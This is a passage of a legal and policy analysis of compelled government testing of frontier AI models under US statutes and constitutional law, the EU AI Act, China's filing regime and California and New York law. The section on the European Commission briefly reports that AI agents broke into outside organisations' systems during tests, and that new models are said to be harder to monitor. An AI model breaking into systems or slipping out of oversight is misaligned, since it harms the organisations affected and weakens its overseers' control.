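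The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk of the kind the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

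Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. The Washington ruling matters more to Anthropic in practice, since one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. On October 13 the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

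If the ruling survives, officials could use the 2018 law to press companies to allow evaluation. A department could refuse to buy any model its own experts have not tested, or to let its contractors use one. That would be easier to defend as supply-chain security than a designation that followed a dispute over contract terms, because untested software is a familiar supply-chain risk. Testing would be a condition of doing business with the government, so a company could decline it by giving up that business.

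This leverage has limits, since Anthropic refused to give up its two restrictions despite losing Pentagon business. A developer with few government customers would have even less reason to give way. A designation also does not give anyone access to a model. It reduces the government's own use of the model, so officials who carry out the threat may know less about it as a result.

The threat may have had more effect on other companies. By late February, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. They may not have objected to the terms anyway. But Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change companies' behaviour, and Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want in negotiations because they might have a legal power.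 A ruling that the Act does not cover AI testing would remove the threat, so officials have a reason to avoid a lawsuit.

### Other existing powers

Ball and Frazier also briefly consider emergency economic powers and communications law, but dismiss both as stretched readings that courts would probably reject. Subpoenas and the All Writs Act, an old statute on court orders, have other problems.

| Power | What it allows | Problem for model testing |
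|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block or regulate transactions involving foreign interests and demand records of them | An American company's release of a model to American customers is not such a transaction |
| Communications Act of 1934 | In war or under threat of war, the president can close or take control of communications facilities | It concerns networks that carry messages; a model is a service at the other end |
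| Subpoenas | An agency, grand jury or congressional committee can demand documents and testimony | They need a proper investigation, and they call for existing evidence rather than new experiments |
| All Writs Act | A federal court can issue orders it needs to carry out its existing powers | There has to be a case already, such as one with a search warrant |

Agencies can use subpoenas and similar orders to obtain documents and answers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can require companies to answer specific questions in writing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children. It could similarly order a developer to explain how it tests for cyberattack skills, if it could connect the question to its own work. A subpoena might also cover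 weights, since they are stored in files, but the agency would have to persuade a judge that it needed the files for its investigation and that the company's test records were not enough.

In 2015 and 2016 the FBI used the All Writs Act of 1789 to try to make Apple help unlock iPhones. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the protection against repeated passcode guesses on a shooter's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case when it found another way into the phone. In a drug case in New York, a different magistrate judge refused a similar request. He concluded that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

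The FBI wanted Apple to remove a safeguard from its own product, much as a tester wants a developer to remove a model's refusals. Apple objected that it would have to write new software, but that objection would be weaker from a developer that already had a helpful-only version of its model. However, the FBI had a warrant for a particular phone. A routine test before release involves no suspect and no pending case, so there would be nothing for an order under the All Writs Act to assist. Rozenshtein notes that the government's position under the Defense Production Act would be stronger than the FBI's was, because that Act grants a power to compel production, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps in powers that courts already have.

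### How far existing law goes

Ball and Frazier doubt that the president can make testing mandatory, and conclude that compelled disclosure of a model fits none of the Defense Production Act's powers neatly. They argue in part that testing a model has little direct connection with a specific defence effort or with the industrial base. This is less persuasive for models that can break into networks, because the Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and a test of whether a model can attack a power grid is plainly relevant to that. The military's demand for these models has also grown since Ball and Frazier wrote in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes a presidential memorandum of June 5 directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

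The government can therefore probably show that frontier models matter to national defence, but it would also have to show that the Act lets it compel testing. The broad readings of the Act by the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA concern products that the government wants to buy and use. When it tests a model, the government may not want to use it at all and may be looking for reasons to keep it off the market. An official could call testing a "service" and order the developer to perform it, but this looks like an attempt to regulate through a purchasing law, and courts applying the major questions doctrine would be suspicious of it.

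Ball and Frazier seem right about a standing requirement that every developer submit every major model before release, but less clearly right about narrower demands. An administration that brought back Biden's reporting duty would have a respectable argument and a precedent, although many Republicans called the original overreach. It could also order priority use of a model already on sale. An order for an unreleased model without safeguards would be legally risky, and an order for the weights would probably fail. Even a legally weak order could work for a while if the company obeyed it before a judge ruled.

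### Bills that would create a duty

Congress could remove most of this doubt with a statute. Among proposed bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would give the government the most access. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service also names the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) as a bill that would mandate evaluation before deployment, but it has a different purpose and would give the government much less access.

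| | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Use of an algorithm in important decisions about people, such as hiring, housing or credit |
| Evaluator | Department of Energy | The developer first, then an independent auditor if harm is plausible |
| What the developer must hand over | On request: code, training data, weights, and details of training and design | Evaluation reports, which go to the Federal Trade Commission |
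| Penalty | At least $1 million for each day of violation, and no deployment without compliance | Action by the commission and the states, and private lawsuits |
| Review | No special appeal; a developer would use the ordinary courts | In court, when someone brings a case |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to provide anything from documents to model weights "on request", so the Energy Department could ask for a few weeks of API access or a full copy of the model. The department already has staff who can do classified tests because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, but developers would want to know how it would protect the weights of competing companies.

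Under the bill, a developer would have to take part in the tests before releasing a model, but it could release the model even if the results were alarming. The bill would thus compel access without creating a licensing system, at least at first. It also directs the department to recommend to Congress, within about a year, a permanent form of federal oversight, which could include licensing.

Its computing threshold may become outdated, because as training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, and a dangerous model could then fall below the threshold. The June 2026 executive order avoids this problem by basing coverage on what a model can do. But officials have to test a model before they know whether it is covered, whereas a company can tell before training begins whether a model will exceed a threshold based on operations. A law could use both, with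 a computing threshold for notifying the government and a capability test for deeper access.

The minimum fine adds up to $365 million over a year. That would ruin a start-up, but a company with tens of billions in annual revenue might tolerate it. The ban on deployment is therefore the more important sanction, if a court would enforce it with an injunction.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 was still a discussion draft in July. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. Neither S. 2938 nor H.R. 6356 has become law. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

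## Constitutional limits on compelled access in the United States

If Congress passed a law like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, developers could no longer argue that officials lacked statutory authority, and the major questions doctrine would be little help to them. They would have to rely on the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches and seizures, the Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the First protects speech.

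Suppose Congress passes a "Weights Act" that requires developers to deliver a copy of a frontier model's weights to a federal facility at least 30 days before release. Government staff there test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A developer that refuses pays a fine for each day of delay. The Act has no provisions on the role of judges, confidentiality or publication. The constitutional analysis would change if Congress required only API access, sent testers to the developer's premises, or had the results published.

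### Searches and the right to object first

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. Seattle convicted a warehouse owner for refusing to let a fire inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *See v. Seattle* (1967), reasoning that without a warrant requirement, inspectors alone would decide whom to search.

Eleven years later, in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied this rule to federal safety inspections. The agency's selection process had picked a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho for inspection, though no one had complained about it. The owner asked for a warrant, the inspector had none, and the Court sided with the owner. But it also made such warrants easy to get. Officials need not suspect a violation if they can show a judge that they chose the business under reasonable standards set by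 a law or an agency.

If a developer refused to admit testers to its premises under the Weights Act, the testers would need a warrant of this kind. They could probably get one quickly if the Act covered every model above a stated threshold, because the judge could see that officials had not singled out the developer. A classified threshold, like the one in the June 2026 executive order, would be harder to defend as a neutral standard.

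Under the Act as written, the developer has to bring the weights to the government and no official enters the building, so the demand is more like a subpoena than a physical search. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court objected that the law punished owners without first letting them put their objections to a neutral decision-maker.

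The Weights Act has the same defect, since its fines start as soon as a developer refuses. Congress could fix this by letting the developer object before a judge and starting the fines only if the judge rejects the objection. This would not slow down most tests. The Court expected few hotel owners to object, and it cited a 2002 count of about 335 federal agency subpoena powers that already worked in roughly this way. But a judge would still ask whether the demand's scope was reasonable. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law requiring Airbnb to hand over data on its hosts every month, partly because the law demanded so much data.

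The government might reply that a pre-release test isn't a search. Drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration their trial data without a warrant, because they are applying for permission to sell. This argument would be fairly strong if refusing only prevented the developer from releasing the model. It is weaker if the law imposes fines, and it doesn't work for models that the developer never plans to sell.

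API access alone would be easier to justify, because testers would see the model's answers but not its weights. After release, testers would hardly need legal power, because the Supreme Court said in *Barlow's* that an inspector may observe without a warrant whatever the public can observe. That would include the answers a paying customer gets. It would not cover tests before release or tests of a helpful-only version, which customers never get. The developer should keep its right to object to those tests, though it would have fewer grounds than if testers sought the weights.

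### Could AI count as closely regulated?

Officials may inspect some businesses without a warrant because their industries are "closely regulated". The EFF, a digital rights group, lists the four such industries that the Supreme Court has recognised: selling alcohol, selling guns, mining and running an automobile junkyard. The Court reasons that anyone who enters such a trade knows to expect inspections.

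Frontier AI has no long history of close regulation. In *Patel*, the US Supreme Court refused to treat even hotels as a closely regulated industry, although they have faced official rules for centuries. However, a long history may not be essential. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court accepted junkyards as closely regulated even though the rules for them were fairly new, because it saw them as a new branch of the long-regulated secondhand trade. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) describes how Uber and Airbnb entered the heavily regulated markets of transport and housing, so a city could argue that they too are new branches of old trades. AI developers don't obviously belong to an older regulated trade, since the government has never closely supervised ordinary software.

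The danger posed by some AI models is a better argument for warrantless inspection. In *Patel*, Justice Sotomayor distinguished hotels from industries that pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", as the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) reports. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court upheld warrantless mine inspections and remarked that it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, could never qualify for them merely because its regulation was recent. This reasoning applies much better to a model that can break into a corporate network by itself than to a hotel.

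Lower courts consider several factors together when deciding whether a business is closely regulated. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, sent a case about a Kansas kennel back to the trial court to decide that question. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of what appears to be the same case lists factors including the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are, and whether other jurisdictions have similar ones. The first two weigh against treating AI developers as closely regulated. The EU's powers slightly favor it under the third, but most American states have nothing comparable.

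A court would therefore probably not treat AI development as closely regulated today, though it might after some years under a detailed federal statute. Even then, *Burger* would require the government to show that inspecting without a warrant was necessary. That would be difficult for a pre-release test, because the developer and the officials both know about it weeks ahead, and the officials have time to seek a warrant. Surprise matters more when officials suspect that a company is hiding an internal model, but a judge can issue a warrant without notifying the company.

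### When disclosure becomes a taking

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government may take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides to register them for sale, and it objected when the agency wanted to publish some of the data and use it to judge competitors' applications. The law had changed twice while Monsanto was submitting data, so the Court considered three periods separately. It found that disclosure could be a taking only for data submitted in the middle period.

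| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No specific promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The agency would not disclose data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes, if disclosure broke the promise and harmed the company |
| After September 30, 1978 | The law told companies in advance how the agency could use and disclose their data | No |

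The result depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it handed over the data. Before 1972, the Trade Secrets Act's criminal penalties for leaks did not give it a strong enough expectation of confidentiality. The Weights Act contains no promise of confidentiality either, so a developer would be in much the same position. Its lawyers should ask Congress for an explicit promise that covers use as well as publication. Otherwise the government might keep the weights secret but let an intelligence agency run the model for its own operations.

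If the government promises a developer confidentiality and later breaks that promise, it may have to pay compensation. If Congress wants officials to publish test scores, it should state this in the Act before any developer submits a model. The Act could list what officials may publish, such as scores and a description of serious risks, and what they may never publish, such as weights and training methods.

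But advance warning does not always protect the government. Massachusetts passed a law in 1996 requiring tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court found that the law took the companies' trade secrets. The companies knew about the law and kept selling cigarettes in the state, but the lead opinion did not accept permission to keep selling as a fair exchange for the secrets. It also objected that the state could publish the lists without showing that anyone's health would improve.

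A court could distinguish *Philip Morris* from *Monsanto* by asking what the company gets in return. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a rule that made growers give up part of their raisin crop. The government cited *Monsanto* and argued that the growers had chosen to sell raisins. Chief Justice Roberts replied, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Frontier models are closer to pesticides if they can help make weapons. But cigarettes are dangerous too, so the Weights Act would be legally safer if it tied each disclosure to a specific danger and let the developer contest the disclosure before publication.

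Forcing a developer to hand over weights also raises a takings problem that forced publication does not, because the government acquires the secret itself. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) distinguishes "per se" takings from regulatory ones. In a per se taking, the government appropriates property, as it did with raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. In a regulatory taking, it restricts property so severely that the restriction counts as a taking, which a court decides by weighing the economic damage, the purpose of the rule and the owner's reasonable expectations. Hattingh knows of no successful per se claim over trade secrets, and notes that the theory suits publication poorly because publication destroys the secret instead of transferring it to the government.

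Under the Weights Act, the government would get a working copy of the model. That gives developers a better per se takings argument than companies usually have over trade secrets, although they would keep their own copy and the trade secret would remain intact. If officials tested the model for 30 days and deleted it, a court would probably find that the developer had lost little. If they kept it and used it for government work, the developer could reasonably demand the licence fee they had avoided.

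If the government has only API access, it never holds the weights, and most of this argument no longer applies. Testing on the developer's premises also leaves the weights in place, but officials must enter private property. The Supreme Court held in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that a rule giving union organisers access to farms was a per se taking. It added that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings when access is a condition of a permit or other benefit. Congress could therefore make testing a condition of release and limit visits to what the tests require.

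### Are weights, training choices or outputs speech?

A developer that relied on the First Amendment would first have to show that the law affected speech at all. Giving weights to a government laboratory in confidence does not obviously stop anyone from speaking or make the developer say anything in public.

A developer's lawyers might start with cases about computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption program. A trial judge and then an appeals panel agreed that his source code, which people can read, was speech. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a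 machine runs, because both give instructions to a computer rather than ideas to a reader.

The distinction is sensible, but not every court has accepted it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated object code as speech too, but it upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. The Weights Act would have a similar defence, since a test of whether a model can break into a network concerns the model's function.

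Training choices look more like expression. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes how developers can gather data reflecting the views they want and adjust the weights until the model tends to produce those views. A newspaper editor also shapes opinions by choosing what to print but, unlike a developer, who cannot predict most of a model's outputs, knows what is in each article. The paper is mainly about copyright. It argues that weights may lack human authorship because developers control the outputs only indirectly, and it leaves the First Amendment question open.

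The same lack of control is the main objection to treating a model's outputs as the developer's speech. The law professor Peter Salib makes this objection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a model to write, but as the user's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech.

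Even a developer that won on all these points might not defeat a confidential test. Its strongest objection would be to the 30-day wait. Courts distrust prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens, but they allow some administrative ones. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, required such restraints to last only a short, fixed period and to get prompt court review. Mark and Scher expect approval rules for AI to survive under this kind of framework. The Weights Act should therefore let a developer release its model on day 31, even if the tests are unfinished, unless officials go to court.

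The developer would have a stronger claim if the Act required it to give its opinion on how dangerous its model was. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered a law that required companies to report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court found that this probably compelled speech, even though the reports went to the state in confidence. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, similarly distinguishes objective figures, such as how much computing power a company used, from subjective assessments. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring developers to hand over the model and facts about it, and having government testers assess the danger.

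Publishing evaluation results changes the First Amendment speech question only if the developer has to publish them. When officials publish their own findings, the government is speaking, and the developer's complaint is about trade secrets. A law requiring the developer to post the results on its website would be much closer to the California law that xAI is challenging.

### xAI's challenge to a public disclosure law

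California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, how large they are and whether they contain personal information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since 2022. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and was too vague. Its complaint also called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

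On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he applied the test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case. That test requires the state to show that a law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He thought customers could learn something useful from the summaries, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point once both sides had produced more evidence.

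xAI did worse on trade secrets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that Bernal found the takings claim unlikely to succeed as the company had pleaded it, though he accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets. He complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Hattingh had expected this difficulty. A company can say that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries. A developer resisting the Weights Act would not have this problem, since nobody doubts that the weights of an unreleased model are valuable and secret.

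xAI appealed, and in July the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) announced a brief supporting the state. The institute, which defends free speech, wants courts to apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse Bernal's ruling, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

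A win for xAI would threaten laws that make developers publish information, but it would not necessarily threaten confidential testing. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the public interest in training data, which counts against AB 2013 but supports access laws. If a company tells a court that regulators could have the information in confidence, it will find it harder to refuse to give it to them later.

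### Which limits could stop a test

None of these amendments clearly forbids the government from testing a model in confidence before release. The Fourth Amendment could delay a particular test until a judge has heard the developer's objections, but a well-drafted law would comply with it. The Fifth Amendment usually only requires the government to pay compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to block the federal pesticide law and told the company to seek compensation afterwards, so a developer could lose control of its weights before it can argue about their value. The tobacco companies did get an order blocking the Massachusetts law, but that was a state law rather than a federal one.

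The First Amendment comes closest to barring compelled access when officials use the tests to control opinions. Suppose the Weights Act let officials question a model about abortion or immigration and hold back its release if they disliked the answers. If a court accepted that the answers were protected speech, it would almost certainly block that part of the Act, and confidentiality would not change that. In the California case, xAI argued that the state wanted to influence its models' views, but Bernal rejected this because nothing in the law's text supported it. Congress could reduce the risk by listing the dangerous abilities that officials may test for and barring them from holding back a model for any other reason.

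## Compelled access under EU, Chinese and US state law

European Union officials already have the kind of power that the hypothetical Weights Act would create, and they can use it without a judge's prior approval. China requires companies to submit their AI services for a security assessment before the public can use them. California and New York have laws on frontier models that require developers to supply information but don't give officials access to the models.

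### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Four articles of the EU AI Act set out the European Commission's powers, held mostly through its AI Office, over companies that provide general-purpose models.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to judge its compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a breach. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

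*Article 92* covers access to the model itself. The AI Office may test any general-purpose model to check compliance if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a model that poses "systemic risk" to investigate that risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, without first asking for documents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold every frontier model exceeds. Before either kind of test, the office must consult a board of national representatives. The office's staff can run the tests, or the Commission can appoint outside experts. Testers may use an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

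Under *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a recall, which the Commission may request wherever it is "necessary and appropriate". If the provider offers commitments, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

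The Act calls all these demands "requests", but Article 101 allows fines for ignoring them. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently refusing access without showing that the model is dangerous.

The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine is imposed, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider can also ask the EU courts to annul a demand for access, but the demand stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. In the US, by contrast, the Supreme Court has said that businesses should have a chance to object before they face a penalty for refusing.

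Providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. For models already on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which grew out of a proposal to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, amended the Act in July 2026. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27 marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101.

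### How far the testers may go

Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on August 10 and allow testers to ask for the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and alter the model's state as it runs. Testers may have "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". If a developer's engineers use a helpful-only version, the testers can presumably ask for that too. But the access must suit the evaluation's aims, so a developer could object to handing over weights for a test that needs only an API.

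The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logging of the testers' activity. This keeps the test questions secret from the developer, which evaluators can rarely do when they work through a company's servers. But the developer also loses the records that would show someone copying its model, so it has to rely on the Commission's security instead.

Several rules protect trade secrets. Article 78 of the Act binds officials and experts to confidentiality. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must check the expert's security arrangements and look for ties to any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence but cannot veto the appointment. If the Commission opens proceedings for a fine, it may disclose business secrets in its file only under controlled conditions, for instance to named outside lawyers. If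 it disputes that information is secret or finds an overriding reason to disclose it, it must generally give the owner a week to object.

*Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), from the trade association CCIA Europe, called for the draft to better protect providers' rights of defence and the security of their models. The security concern is still partly justified, because nothing in the final rules lets a developer insist that the weights stay on its own premises.

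Articles 91 to 93 do not expressly allow the AI Office to enter a company's buildings. But national authorities that supervise AI systems, the products built on models, can carry out unannounced inspections, enter business premises and reverse-engineer samples, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers, but thinks access is necessary and not enough, because developers still largely define what counts as safe and when to stop testing. An EU team with full access to a model could measure its hacking skills but still lack an agreed standard for what level is unacceptable.

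### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office has so far used its powers to request information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after those powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered safety, security and training methods (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

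That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

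No public report of an evaluation under Article 92 had appeared by early December 2026. An open letter from three civil society groups and their allies, described by Uuk, urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission may still be working through the earlier steps, since it can test for compliance only after finding the documents inadequate. It also calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. But the incidents seem to justify a systemic-risk investigation, which can start without a request for documents. Lack of staff may be part of the reason. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

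### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, providers of the most capable models should have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. As Charnock and colleagues explain, the evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time.

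This commits the company to outside testing but not to government testing, since the company chooses the evaluators. The Code also excuses a company from outside testing if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if its new model is about as safe as one already assessed. A signatory may therefore comply without ever showing a model to an official. Signing can still affect a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when setting one.

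The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. Its first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that has not signed has the same legal duties but must persuade the AI Office that it meets them in some other way.

### China's filing system

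China's main rules apply to AI services for the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, brought its Interim Measures for generative AI into force on August 15, 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that Article 17 requires providers whose models can influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register before release. The rules define these criteria only loosely. In practice, they cover all public-facing AI services in China, including foreign models, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

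Pi and colleagues describe two overlapping filings. To file the algorithm behind a service, a company applies online, names the person responsible, describes the product and how users reach it, and completes a security self-assessment on a CAC template. For a large model, it must also supply its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and the test questions it used. It then goes through repeated rounds of consultation and testing with the local CAC office. Pi and colleagues note that this hybrid process has no explicit legal basis.

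The listed materials do not include weights, so the officials' tests seem closer to API access with supporting documents than to the access the EU's procedural rules allow. The CAC can still ask for more after launch. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give "necessary" technical help. It also forbids inspectors from leaking commercial secrets.

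The tests concentrate on what a service says to its users, so a model could do well on them and still be able to break into a corporate network. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) examined the 2024 security standard, which listed 31 risks, including the promotion of ethnic hatred and gender discrimination. Companies had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since taken its place. It is formally a recommendation but serves as the benchmark for approval.

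*AI Risk Categorization Decoded* describes the result as government licensing, which is fair because a company that has not filed may be unable to launch, and app stores have removed products without a filing number. By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations, or about 150 approvals a month since the first list in August 2022. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, and the volume supports that doubt.

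The CAC publishes lists of approved algorithms with each one's name, owner, purpose and number but no test results, so outsiders learn little about individual cases. They can still use the lists to date registrations. DeepSeek's first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous.

The system may soon extend to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes plans for filing, testing and recalls where agents work in sensitive sectors. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey from October, China had not yet passed a comprehensive AI law.

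### Where California and New York stop

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time they release a model, a report summarising their assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority with jurisdiction, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

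New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law requires a developer to let anyone outside the company test its model. A California developer that used no outside evaluators need only say so in its report. An official who doubts the summary of a risk assessment cannot use either law to demand the underlying results, run new tests on the model, or delay its release until someone has checked. California's attorney general could subpoena records when investigating a false report, but those records would cover only what the company had tested.

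### Models that stay inside the company

Often only a developer's own staff can use its best model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites METR's finding that developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of frontier models and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. China's Interim Measures, by contrast, do not apply to a company that develops generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

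It is unclear whether the EU Act applies to internal models. Its duties for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the Union market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. But Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer puts its own system built on that model into service. A coding assistant for the company's engineers could be such a system. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

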